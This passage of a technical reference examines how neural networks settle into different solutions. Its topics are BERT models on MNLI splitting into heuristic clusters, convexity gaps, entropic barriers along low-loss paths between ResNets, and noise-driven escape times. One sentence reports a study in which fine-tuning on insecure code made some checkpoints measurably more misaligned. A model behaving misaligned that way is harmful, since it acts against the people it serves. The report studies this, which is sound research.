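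HANS also tests two narrower shortcuts. A model may accept any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, or any that is a constituent (a complete phrase or clause) of the premise. The constituent shortcut fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

MNLI is a less exact example than the duck and cow photographs, because word overlap does not predict every label. The models reach a similar loss but rely on overlap and sentence structure to different degrees.

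### A hundred runs with the same data

On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two models agreed on an average of 93.1 percent of the labels. On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent, with a mean of 28. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so even the best models were barely better than chance, and most were relying on word overlap.

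Accuracy varied more between models on some sentence types. It ranged from 0 to 66 percent when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". But no model scored above 4 percent on passive sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor.

McCoy and colleagues did not measure the loss surface, but they suggested that it has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so the initial weights and the order of the data determine which one the network ends up in.

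### The convexity gap

Juneja and colleagues began with the five models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS, which they called generalizing, and the five that did worst, which they called heuristic. The loss on held-out MNLI pairs rose along straight lines between a generalizing and a heuristic model, but not along those between two models of the same kind.

To compare all 100 models, they defined the convexity gap, a more sensitive measure than the straight-line barrier. It is the highest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between two models, where a stretch's barrier is how far the loss rises above a weighted average of the losses at its two ends.

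For example, suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.50, 0.42, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.50. None of these values is higher than the loss at the ends, so the barrier for the whole line is zero. But between the second and fourth points, the loss rises from 0.42 to 0.46 at the third, so the convexity gap is 0.04. The gap is zero when the loss is convex along the line, and any bump makes it positive.

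They evaluated the loss at intervals of one tenth along the line between each pair of models, using 512 random examples. Spectral clustering then converted the gaps into coordinates that place models with small gaps between them close together. It used these coordinates to divide the models into two clusters. A model's position is the difference between its distances from the two cluster centres. The method does not use HANS scores, so it does not force the clusters to match them.

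### What the two clusters do

Of the 100 models, 88 fall in one cluster and 12 in the other. If these clusters are the minima that McCoy and colleagues had in mind, training is more likely to reach one minimum than the other.

| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on HANS word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
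| Standard deviation on HANS word overlap | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and the larger one as using syntax. They base the second description on the larger cluster's use of the constituent shortcut. Models in the smaller cluster tend to use this shortcut less, which they attribute to a failure to learn what a constituent is. The larger cluster has learned enough syntax to use the constituent shortcut, so neither cluster has simply learned the task correctly.

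The bag-of-words description is only approximate. A model that strictly followed word overlap would also accept "The artist slept", because all its words appear in the premise, and so would fail the constituent test completely. The bag-of-words cluster instead does slightly better on that test than the other cluster.

A later study of the same models, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), states that splitting them by HANS score is "essentially equivalent" to splitting them by connectivity. That claim is too strong. All 12 models in the smaller cluster score below about 16 percent on word overlap, but so do eight or nine models in the larger cluster, if its scores are normally distributed. Cluster membership accounts for only about 29 percent of the variance in HANS scores, as calculated for this reference from the means and standard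 deviations in the table.

Much of the remaining variation is within the larger cluster. Juneja and colleagues note that its members near the boundary behave somewhat more like the heuristic models than the others do. The heuristic therefore changes gradually with a model's position, and the division into two clusters is a simplification.

### Sharpness as a predictor

The barriers might simply reflect sharper minima among the heuristic models. To check this, Juneja and colleagues moved every parameter by a tiny amount, about 0.00001 for parameters close to zero, and searched for the combination of movements that raised the loss most. They expressed that rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss. The table compares how well this sharpness and a model's position between the clusters predict accuracy on HANS word overlap. It gives the absolute values of the correlations.

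| Predictor | Size of correlation |
|---|---|
| Position, from convexity gaps in held-out loss | 0.674 |
| Position, from convexity gaps in training loss | 0.695 |
| Position, from distances between parameters | 0.600 |
| Position, from barriers over the whole line | 0.499 |
| Sharpness | 0.242 |

Position from the held-out loss accounts for about 45 percent of the variance and sharpness for about 6 percent, based on the squared correlations. With 100 models, chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.1, so the association with sharpness may be real but is weak.

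If flat and sharp models use nearly the same mix of heuristics, a drift toward lower sharpness would not by itself sort these models by heuristic, although it did so on the two-cue ellipse.

The comparison does not directly test drift, though. Label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian, while this measure depends on the combination of weight changes that raises the loss most. Two models can be equally steep in their steepest direction and have very different traces. The 100 models also have similar sharpness, between about 2.4 and 3.1 percent, so the data can't show what would happen to a much sharper model. Comparing finished models also does not show whether sharpness rises or falls on the way from one to another.

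### Heuristic or general quality

The clusters may reflect how well the models learned MNLI overall, rather than which heuristic they use. A model's position between the clusters correlates more strongly with accuracy on MNLI (0.737) than with accuracy on HANS word overlap (0.674).

Juneja and colleagues reply that the division into two clusters fits HANS better than MNLI. The best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on word overlap, but only 1 standard deviation below it on MNLI. They also note that models that avoid the constituent shortcut tend to do worse on MNLI, which suggests the clusters differ in their knowledge of syntax. However, they measured the gaps and the MNLI accuracy on the same held-out data, which could inflate the correlation between the two.

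This reply is reasonable, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations. A model that misses some of the syntax will also make more mistakes on ordinary sentence pairs, so the clusters could differ in both respects.

The task in a third dataset, CoLA, is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Of 48 models fine-tuned on it, one accounted for all the substantial gaps. That model scored about the same as the others on sentences from familiar sources and better than all of them on sentences from new sources. This is the opposite of MNLI, where the small cluster generalized worst, but one model is very weak evidence.

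### Do other language models split the same way?

The clusters may be specific to BERT and to this way of training it. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was pretrained for longer. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, it scored roughly 70 to 80 percent on HANS word overlap. The barriers between RoBERTa models were about as large as those between BERT models, but they did not divide the models into clear clusters. A barrier between two models therefore does not by itself show that they use different heuristics.

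The clusters also mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's classifier head alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Training the head alone is a convex problem, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same point. The result suggests that the random initial head, which affects the first updates to the rest of the network, helps determine which cluster a model ends up in. But HANS scores shifted only slightly, so separate clusters cannot be the only reason those scores vary.

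Juneja and colleagues suggest that BERT might have benefited from longer pretraining, but Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) later found in *The Butterfly Effect* that more pretraining sometimes makes fine-tuning language models less stable.

Research on larger models supports parts of the BERT result, but in different settings:

- *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained pairs of models on the same behaviour with different random seeds, using 18 foundation models. For five rule-based behaviours, such as copying text or applying a cipher, even the worst of the tested points on the straight line between the two trained models kept a median of 98 percent of what training had gained. This resembles the connections within a BERT cluster. But the test measured how well the models followed the rule, not their loss, and the training aimed at one behaviour instead of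 leaving two heuristics open.
- *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) retrained transformers, the type of network that BERT belongs to, after resetting all their weights. Straight low-loss lines appeared only on small datasets. On large ones, such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, barriers remained even after an extensive search for matching orders of the attention heads (the parallel units that relate words to one another).
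- *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned ten versions of the language model Pythia-410M that differed only in their pretraining seed. The test asked for combinations of two facts that the models had learned separately. Scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, and training two weak versions to imitate the internal representations of strong ones raised their scores to about 0.5.

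Theus, Cabodi and colleagues argue in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that reordering units does not remove every symmetry of a transformer, so equivalent models can still appear in separate basins. This is less likely to explain the BERT clusters, because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues also tried to realign the units within each attention head and found that the units already matched, though they acknowledge they may have missed another reordering.

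The Pythia result fits a guess by McCoy and colleagues that models would vary even more if each had its own pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the starting point matters even within a single pretraining run. It fine-tuned successive checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly during pretraining. In both studies, how a model generalizes depends partly on its state before fine-tuning, and therefore before any drift near the end of fine-tuning. Neither result shows whether barriers separate models that learned different heuristics from the same starting point.

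### Movement late in training

Juneja and colleagues used another dataset, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), to test whether models change cluster during training. The task in QQP is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. They fine-tuned 100 BERT models on it and again found two clusters. They tested for the word-overlap shortcut with PAWS-QQP, in which reordering a question's words can change its meaning.

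Each model was compared at steps 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110, the end of training. Some models near the boundary of the heuristic cluster moved toward the larger, generalizing cluster. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Most models had therefore settled into a cluster before training was half over.

Drift toward a better heuristic is only one possible explanation for the movement near the boundary. The models were still learning the task, so the ordinary gradient could have moved them. They also trained with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step, and without label noise, so the label-noise theorems do not apply directly.

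The difference in behaviour between the clusters is also small. On PAWS-QQP, the mean F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, is 0.436 in the larger cluster and 0.424 in the smaller. A model's position between the clusters correlates more strongly with F1 on ordinary QQP pairs (0.859) than with F1 on PAWS-QQP (0.642). Juneja and colleagues concede that word order may not be the right way to describe how the clusters differ.

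### A curved path between the clusters

Juneja and colleagues conclude from the QQP result that the clusters are distinct local minima that can trap a model during training. But in an appendix, they report finding a low-loss path between a heuristic model and a generalizing one on MNLI. The path is a chain of straight segments, and finding it took only about 720 training steps. The loss on held-out MNLI pairs stays nearly constant along the path, so at least these two models are not in isolated valleys.

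On the straight line between a heuristic and a generalizing model, the MNLI loss has a peak but the HANS loss does not. On the curved path, the HANS loss has peaks while the MNLI loss stays nearly flat, so the path passes through models that fit ordinary sentence pairs but do badly on HANS. Juneja and colleagues find it notable that gradient descent reaches generalizing models at all when so many heuristic ones have the same loss.

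Low-loss paths do not always pass through worse models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) connected a language model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, another optimizer. Along the path, the loss on familiar text rose only slightly, and the loss on text from another source fell below the weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

Since a flat path exists, the straight-line barrier cannot explain why BERT models would stay in their cluster on MNLI. Training may end before a model can travel along the path, or noise may not push it in that direction. An entropic barrier is also possible, but Juneja and colleagues measured only the loss along the path, not the curvature.

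## ResNets joined by low-loss paths on which curvature rises

Di Carlo and colleagues measured loss and curvature along low-loss paths between image classifiers. Their main networks are Wide ResNet-16-4s, 16-layer residual networks with four times the usual number of channels, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. The loss stays low along the whole path between two networks, but the curvature rises well above its value at either end. When training is noisy, this rise pushes the parameters back toward the ends.

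### Finding a low-loss path

In 2018 two groups independently showed that curved low-loss paths join separately trained networks. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) used either a quadratic curve or two straight segments with one bend. Test error rose to 90 percent (chance level) on the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but stayed nearly constant on the curved paths.

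The function a network computes changes substantially along these paths even though the loss does not, so the paths do more than rescale a network's weights or renumber its units. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of the network 40 percent of the way along it. The error was as low as when they combined the networks at the two ends.

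Draxler and colleagues found their paths with AutoNEB (automated nudged elastic band), a method from molecular physics that Di Carlo and colleagues also use. It places intermediate networks, called pivots, along the straight line between the two minima and moves them downhill at right angles to the path. It then adds pivots wherever the loss between two neighbours is much higher than expected from their own losses. Without the right-angle restriction, the pivots would slide down toward the ends and leave the highest stretch of the path unexamined.

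Draxler and colleagues repeated the last two steps 14 times for each path. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.016 at the ends and 0.032 at the highest point of the path, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. Paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, where the loss for ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298.

They argue from these results that all low-loss parameters form a single connected component. Kuditipudi and colleagues' caution about typical solutions applies here, because all ten solutions for each architecture came from ordinary training.

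### Curvature along the path

Di Carlo and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs with momentum and weight decay, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 in four stages. They then estimated the curvature at each pivot in three ways. To find the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, they repeatedly multiplied a vector by the Hessian, which turns the vector toward the direction of highest curvature. For the trace, they used the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients that approximates the Hessian near a minimum. They estimated the leading part of the spectrum from the same gradients on 1,024 training examples.

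Both the trace and the largest eigenvalue rose toward the middle of the path, for several pairs of networks and for repeated searches between the same pair. On the path whose spectrum was examined, all the leading eigenvalues rose, so the valley's walls became steeper in many directions. The loss often fell slightly just inside the path, then stayed about constant.

Di Carlo and colleagues consider whether lower loss or an effectively smaller learning rate explains the rise in curvature, since either can make a network sharper. They reply that the loss stops falling after the second pivot while the curvature keeps rising. This addresses the effect of loss but does not fully rule out an effect of noise. The pivots trained for about 25 epochs and the ends for 200, and Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest that the coupling between neighbouring pivots reduces the noise acting on each one. Since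 noise moves parameters toward flatter regions, the pivots may be sharper partly because they trained for less time and with less noise.

### Deriving the entropic force

In the toy landscape V(x, y) = ½g(y)x², where y is position along the path and x is displacement up a wall of curvature g(y), the force along the path is

−∂V/∂y = −½g′(y)x².

Noise at temperature T keeps x fluctuating around zero with a mean square of T/g(y), so the fluctuations are smaller where the wall is steeper. If x settles much faster than y changes, x² can be replaced by this mean, which gives

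average force = −½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −(T/2) · d ln g(y)/dy.

This is the force from an effective potential V_eff(y) = (T/2) ln g(y).

Di Carlo and colleagues print the potential as T ln g(y), without the factor of one half. The Gibbs distribution, which gives the long-run probability of each position at a fixed temperature, shows that the half belongs there. The probability of finding the particle at (x, y) is proportional to exp(−g(y)x²/2T). Adding up over all x gives

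P(y) ∝ √(2πT/g(y)) ∝ g(y)^(−1/2).

Setting this equal to exp(−V_eff/T), up to a constant, gives V_eff = (T/2) ln g(y). The printed formula lacks the ½ because the calculation of the average force drops it from the loss. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (Wei and Schwab, 2019) keeps it in the corresponding equation, and Schwab is an author of both papers. The omission doesn't change the direction of the force or affect the experiments, but it would square the predicted probabilities.

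A result about particles diffusing through narrow channels leads to the same formula. *Biased diffusion in confined media* gives the effective potential in a channel of varying width h as −T ln h, where T is the temperature in units of energy. The valley's width is about √(T/g), and substituting this for h gives (T/2) ln g plus a constant.

### More noise does not lower the barrier

A real valley has many walls, and their contributions to V_eff add up. If k of them each become 1.5 times steeper in the middle of the path, the particle is 1.5^(−k/2) times as likely to be found there as in an equally long stretch near an end. This factor is 0.82 for one wall, 0.017 for 20 walls and about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for 100 walls. A modest rise in curvature can therefore be a strong barrier if it occurs in enough directions, and the largest eigenvalue alone is a poor measure of the barrier's strength.

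The temperature cancels out of this factor because V_eff is proportional to T. For a loss barrier of height ΔL, the corresponding factor is exp(−ΔL/T), which rises toward 1 as the noise gets stronger. The table compares the two factors, again relative to an equally long stretch near an end.

| Temperature T | Loss higher by 0.05, same curvature | Same loss, 20 walls 1.5 times steeper |
|---|---|---|
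| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.017 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.017 |

*Entropic transport* (2009) describes the same contrast in physical channels, where heating raises an entropic barrier but leaves an energetic one unchanged. At an entropic barrier, doubling the temperature T still makes the particle move twice as fast, because it doubles both the average force and the variance of the random movement along the path. The odds that the particle crosses before it falls back stay the same.

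These numbers assume noise of equal strength in every direction. Wei and Schwab argue that minibatch noise near a minimum is instead roughly proportional to the Hessian. If so, as with label noise, the mean square displacement up a wall (here about η/(2B)) doesn't depend on the wall's curvature, and the force along the valley depends on the slope of the Hessian's trace rather than the slope of ln g.

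The chance of crossing also differs. In the limit that Li and colleagues study, label noise never carries the parameters over a ridge of sharpness. The factor 1.5^(−k/2) therefore illustrates how curvature can confine a network, but does not estimate how often SGD would cross such a ridge.

### Releasing networks inside the path

To measure the force in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues started models partway along a path and trained them further. Ordinary SGD left the path, so the researchers repeatedly let it take 15 unconstrained steps and then moved the parameters to the closest point on the path.

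The free steps are essential because the force depends on displacement up the walls, which takes several steps to build up. Projecting after every step would remove this displacement, while projecting too rarely would let the model move far from the path.

With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.02, the models moved back to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from that end took longer. They returned faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates. In the comparison of learning rates, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so longer steps alone do not explain the faster return.

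The models returned even though the loss rises just before the end. In the toy landscape, this happens when the effective potential falls by more than the loss rises. For 20 walls that are 1.5 times steeper inside the path than at its end, the potential falls by (T/2) · 20 · ln 1.5, or about 4T. The particle would therefore tend to move outward if the loss rose by less than that.

In the simplest version of the theory, temperature is proportional to η/B, so the entropic force is proportional to 1/B and the return time should grow in proportion to the batch size B. Di Carlo and colleagues found that it grew roughly exponentially. The slope of the loss may explain part of the difference. If the entropic force is a/B and the loss pushes the other way with strength b, the net force is a/B − b. This falls faster than 1/B and reaches zero at B = a/b, so above that batch size the model would not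 return at all.

Adam, on which AdamW is based, and SGD with momentum also brought the models back faster than plain SGD did. The result for SGD with momentum is hard to interpret because momentum makes the effective step larger, and the time scale doesn't correct for this.

Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that crossing an entropic barrier is "statistically extremely unlikely", but the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that noise produces a force toward the ends of these particular paths. Without the projection, SGD leaves the path, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would return to the same end, reach the other end by a different route, or settle somewhere else.

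### The same force moves and confines

On the two-cue ellipse, curvature fell all the way from one cue to the other, so drift toward lower curvature carried the model across. On the ResNet paths, curvature rises from both ends, so the same drift returns a model to the end where it started. Drift can therefore keep a model near one solution even when a low-loss path connects it to another.

Noisy training makes such a profile likely. A network that has trained for 200 epochs with noise has already moved toward flatter parameters, so many of the paths that leave it will lead to higher curvature. If a network starts at a sharp solution instead, many paths will lead to lower curvature. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* also built a low-loss path between two ResNet18 networks that had trained without weight decay and at a constant learning rate, to make them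 sharp. If the middle of such a path is flatter than its ends, the entropic force would push a model toward the middle. It would also push a model away from the deliberately bad starting points that Damian, Ma and Lee used, if low-loss paths lead from those points toward flatter solutions.

SGD can also travel a long way without meeting a loss barrier. Wei and Schwab trained a ResNet18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs at a constant learning rate. From thousands of points during training, they ran gradient descent without noise until the training loss was about 0.005 or less. After the first few epochs, straight segments of low loss joined each solution to the next, and the validation loss changed along the chain. Entropic confinement opposes only movement toward higher curvature, so it does not rule out travel along such a connected valley.

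### Copies that share their early training

Di Carlo and colleagues also asked when in training a network becomes confined. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to epoch k, then copied it and trained each copy further with the data in a different order. After training, they measured the loss and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian along the straight line between two copies.

The loss barrier shrank rapidly as k increased, but a bump in curvature remained at values of k where the loss was already almost flat. The ratio of the highest value on the line to the lowest was larger for the loss when k was small, and larger for the curvature when k was large. ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

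In their interpretation, loss barriers determine which region a network enters early in training, and entropic forces matter more for where it finally settles. The order in which the bumps disappear supports this, but we cannot tell from the ratios which barrier is stronger. In the toy landscape, the strength of a loss barrier depends on its height relative to T, while the strength of an entropic barrier depends on how many directions become steeper. If the largest eigenvalue alone rose by half, the chance of being in the middle would fall only to 0.82 of what it would otherwise be. The straight line is also only one route between two copies, and a curved route might avoid the bump.

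### Another path may be flatter

As with loss barriers, a path search gives only an upper bound on the lowest entropic barrier. AutoNEB lowers the loss at the pivots without looking for low curvature, so its path may cross a region of high curvature even when a flatter route exists. Garipov and colleagues showed that paths between the same two networks can differ widely. They trained two one-bend paths between a pair of VGG-16 networks, and the bends ended up 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the networks. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their search methods bias the choice of path, but note that curvature rises both on AutoNEB paths and on straight lines.

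Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (*SAM-on-the-Curve*, 2026) tested the effect of this choice by searching directly for a flat path. They joined two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a standard low-loss curve, and then with a second curve trained to keep the loss low at nearby parameters too. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss that a small change to the parameters can cause.

| Sharpness | Standard curve | Curve trained to be flat |
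|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Average along the curve | 0.35 | 0.23 |

About half of the midpoint sharpness on the standard curve was therefore avoidable. Sharpness still peaked in the middle of the flatter curve, which suggests that the rise is not just due to failing to look for a flatter path. But the experiment used only one pair of ResNet-18s, and it measured curvature only in the most sharply curved direction, whereas an entropic barrier depends on curvature in all directions.

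A calculation along a single path, even the flattest one, cannot show how likely SGD is to be between two solutions. The zero-loss set has millions of dimensions, and the middle region may contain far more solutions than the regions near the ends. SGD could therefore be likely to be somewhere in the middle region even if it is unlikely to be at any particular solution there.

### Cues and generalization

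Di Carlo and colleagues' paths join networks that had different random seeds but were trained on the same images in the same way. These networks probably rely on similar cues, though nobody tested this. The experiment therefore shows that curvature can rise between two solutions, but not that it rises between solutions that use different cues. Measuring the trace along the curves that Lubana and colleagues found between networks that use the box and networks that use the picture would help test this. Drift would tend to preserve whichever cue the network had learned if the trace has a peak along every such curve that a search can find, but it could change the cue if the trace falls steadily from one end to the other.

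Di Carlo and colleagues also conjecture that entropic barriers separate solutions that generalize from those that overfit, which would help explain why long training does not usually make networks overfit. They cite the BERT clusters as evidence that models in the same basin generalize alike, but their own experiments do not include a path to an overfitted network.

The conjecture requires curvature to rise on the way to the bad solutions. That is plausible for Damian, Ma and Lee's adversarial starting point, where the trace fell as test accuracy improved. It need not hold in general, because Wen and colleagues' memorizing network is as flat as the one that is correct on every input. If curvature were higher between those two networks, it would keep a model near the memorizing network as strongly as near the correct one.

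## Crossing a barrier by noise: how long it takes and what it favours

Drift stays on one component of the zero-loss set, so it can't move a network between the isolated solutions of the one-unit model, where a loss barrier of ¼ separates cue 1 from cue 2. Noise can sometimes do so by pushing the parameters to higher loss until they pass a saddle. Formulas developed to study chemical reaction rates give the waiting time for such a crossing and the solutions that noise favours in the long run, but they assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere. SGD noise gets weaker as the network fits the data better, which changes both the waiting time and which solutions are favoured.

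### How long a crossing takes

Suppose the parameters follow gradient flow with constant noise in every direction,

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW,

where T is the temperature and W is Brownian motion. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews what mathematicians know about the mean time this process takes to get from a minimum x to another minimum over the lowest saddle z between them. At low temperature, the Eyring-Kramers formula gives

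mean time ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) · √(|det H(z)| / det H(x)) · exp((L(z) − L(x))/T),

where H is the Hessian and λ₁ is its single negative eigenvalue at the saddle. The exponential reflects how rarely the random kicks add up to a climb of that height. The factor in front depends on the shape of the landscape. A flatter minimum makes the wait longer, and a broader pass makes it shorter. The formula dates from the 1930s and 1940, but a full proof came only in 2004.

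The rest of this calculation is this reference's own. In the one-unit model, both eigenvalues of the Hessian are 4 at the solution (1, 0), and they are 4 and −2 at the saddle (½, ½). The factor in front is therefore (2π/2)·√(8/16), or about 2.22. A second saddle at (½, −½) offers an equally easy exit, and both exits lead to cue 2, so the mean time halves:

mean time to switch cue ≈ 1.11 · exp(1/(4T)).

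To express this in SGD steps, let the gradient noise have variance σ² in each direction. Then T = ησ²/2, and one unit of time equals 1/η steps. The table uses σ² = 4.

| Learning rate η | Temperature T | Time scale of drift, 1/η² steps | Mean time to switch cue | The same in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,600 | 165 | 6,600 |
| 0.0125 | 0.025 | 6,400 | 24,500 | 2 million |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 80 billion | 16 trillion |

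The one-unit model has no drift, so the third column shows only the time scale of the drift theorems. Halving the learning rate makes drift four times slower but squares the exponential factor in the crossing time. This supports Li and colleagues' presumption that a low learning rate prevents jumps within the η⁻² steps they consider.

Waiting times vary widely around the mean, and at low temperature they follow an exponential distribution. At η = 0.0125, about 40 percent of runs would switch cue within a million steps.

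Berglund points out that the formula can't hold if a Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, because the factor in front would then be zero or infinite. The Hessian for a network with more parameters than training examples typically has zero eigenvalues at every solution, so the formula doesn't apply to such a network without modification.

### What unlimited time would favour

If the process runs for long enough, it forgets where it started and follows the Gibbs distribution, with probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T). Adding this up over the valley around an isolated minimum x gives the minimum a total weight of about

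(2πT)^(D/2) · exp(−L(x)/T) / √det H(x).

At low temperature the lowest minima have almost all the weight, and among equally low minima the flatter ones have more. If two minima have the same loss but 20 of the curvatures are half as large at one, that minimum has 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the weight of the other. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2018) conjectures that SGD also concentrates on flat minima with a large volume. Flatness here depends on the product of the curvatures, whereas label-noise drift lowers their sum.

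In the one-unit model the four solutions have the same loss and the same Hessian, so in the long run each cue has half the probability. The probabilities stay equal when cue 2 is doubled in size, because the curvatures are then 4 and 16 at every solution. Yet the model learned the larger cue in about 98 percent of runs when trained from small random weights, a preference that constant noise would slowly erase.

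Weight decay would restore some preference for the larger cue. When cue 2 is twice as large, its solutions have a weight of ½ instead of 1, so the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is smaller for them. With λ = 0.05 and T = 0.01, cue 2 is about six times as probable as cue 1, according to a calculation made for this report. A small difference in the objective can thus favour one cue even when the minima are equally sharp, though at this temperature the preference would take billions of units of time to appear.

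When the solutions form continuous sets, the dimension of each set also affects its weight. A direction with curvature h contributes a factor of √(2πT/h) to the weight, while a flat direction contributes its length. For example, in two dimensions, a curve of solutions of length 1 with curvature 4 across it has about 8 times the weight of an isolated solution with curvature 4 in both directions at T = 0.01, and about 80 times at T = 0.0001. As T approaches zero, all the weight concentrates on the sets with the most flat dimensions. By Cooper's count, though, solutions typically have the same number of flat dimensions whichever cue they use, so this effect may not often favour one cue over another.

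Shi, Su and Jordan (2020), in *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators*, model SGD with the same kind of noise, setting T to half the learning rate. The Gibbs distribution exists only if the loss grows fast enough far from the origin, which weight decay can ensure. Without weight decay, the solutions uv = 1 of the earlier toy model extend to infinity and the total Gibbs weight is infinite, so no long-run distribution of this form exists.

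Under further regularity conditions, Shi and colleagues show that the process approaches the Gibbs distribution at a rate of about exp(−2H/η), where H depends only on the loss. In the one-unit model, the crossing times above correspond to H = ¼. The process therefore takes about as long to lose its initial bias towards a cue as to cross the barrier.

### Noise that depends on position

SGD noise comes from differences between training examples, so its strength and direction vary across the parameter space. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, approximate its covariance near a minimum by H/B, the Hessian divided by the batch size. Their formula for the mean time to leave a valley is

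(2π/|h_z|) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/h_x + (1 − s)/|h_z|)],

where ΔL is the height of the barrier, h_x and h_z are the curvatures at the minimum and the saddle along the escape route, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route.

The curvature h_x now appears inside the exponential because a steeper wall brings stronger noise. If 2BΔL/η = 40, s = ½ and h_z = −2, doubling h_x from 4 to 8 shortens the mean wait by a factor of about 12. Under constant noise, the same doubling would shorten it only by a factor of √2 (about 1.4). The exponential dependence on h_x is the basis for Xie and colleagues' claim that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones.

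With squared error, however, the approximation fails at a perfect fit, where minibatch noise vanishes but the Hessian does not. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, correct this by setting the covariance to 2L(θ)H/B, which is proportional to the loss as well as the Hessian. In their experiments, noise strength was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, for a fully connected network on pictures of clothing and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

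Near a minimum, noise that scales with the loss makes SGD behave as if it were moving with constant-strength noise on the landscape log L, apart from a change in the speed of time. The barrier height is then the difference in log L, so the escape time depends on the ratio of the losses at the saddle and the minimum:

escape time ∝ [L(z)/L(x)]^(B/(ηh_x) + 1 − n/2),

where n is the number of directions with substantial curvature at the minimum. An earlier study, *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020), had also found a polynomial dependence on barrier height, in one dimension. The dependence on batch size and learning rate is still exponential, because B/η is in the exponent.

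For example, if B/(ηh_x) = 5 and n = 2, the exponent is 5. If the loss is 0.1 at the minimum and 0.2 at the saddle, the ratio is 2 and the escape time is proportional to 2^5 = 32. If the loss is 0.001 at the minimum and 0.101 at the saddle, the barrier is just as high, but the ratio is 101 and the escape time is about 300 million times longer. A minimum with zero loss is absorbing, meaning that SGD can reach it but never leave, because the escape time is infinite.

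If every solution is absorbing, no single long-run distribution describes SGD, because a run stays at whichever solution it reaches, whether that solution uses shape or background. Label noise or any training set that the network can't fit exactly removes this obstacle. Weight decay can have a similar effect, because the individual gradients need not be zero at a minimum of the penalized objective.

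### Noise that vanishes at the saddle

Noise at the solution is still not enough for a crossing. Another calculation made for this reference, using the one-unit model with label noise, shows why. With label errors of ±1 and one example per batch, the noise covariance at each solution is exactly H, as Xie and colleagues assume. At η = 0.05, counting both exits, their formula predicts that the cue changes after an average of between 400 and 4,700 steps, depending on s.

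The model never changes cue, because a = w₁ + w₂ and b = w₁ − w₂ keep their signs under label noise. Near the saddle at b = 0, the noise in the direction of b is proportional to b, so it vanishes at the saddle. The formula instead assumes that the noise there is proportional to |h_z|.

Mori and colleagues' formula also predicts a finite crossing time, because it assumes that the network's sensitivity to its parameters is roughly constant throughout the valley. But in this model the relevant sensitivity falls to zero on the way to the saddle. Large networks may be less regular than this model, but the example shows that measurements near a minimum can't establish how often SGD crosses the barrier.

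Both theories also leave out drift along the flat directions. Mori and colleagues treat these directions as frozen and assume that the steep directions don't change within a valley. Xie and colleagues argue that diffusion along the flat paths found by Draxler and colleagues is negligible. Ignoring this motion may be reasonable over short periods, but a small drift can accumulate over η⁻² steps, as it did on the two-cue ellipse. If a curved low-loss path joins two cues, a theory based only on saddles would leave it out.

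### Large deviations

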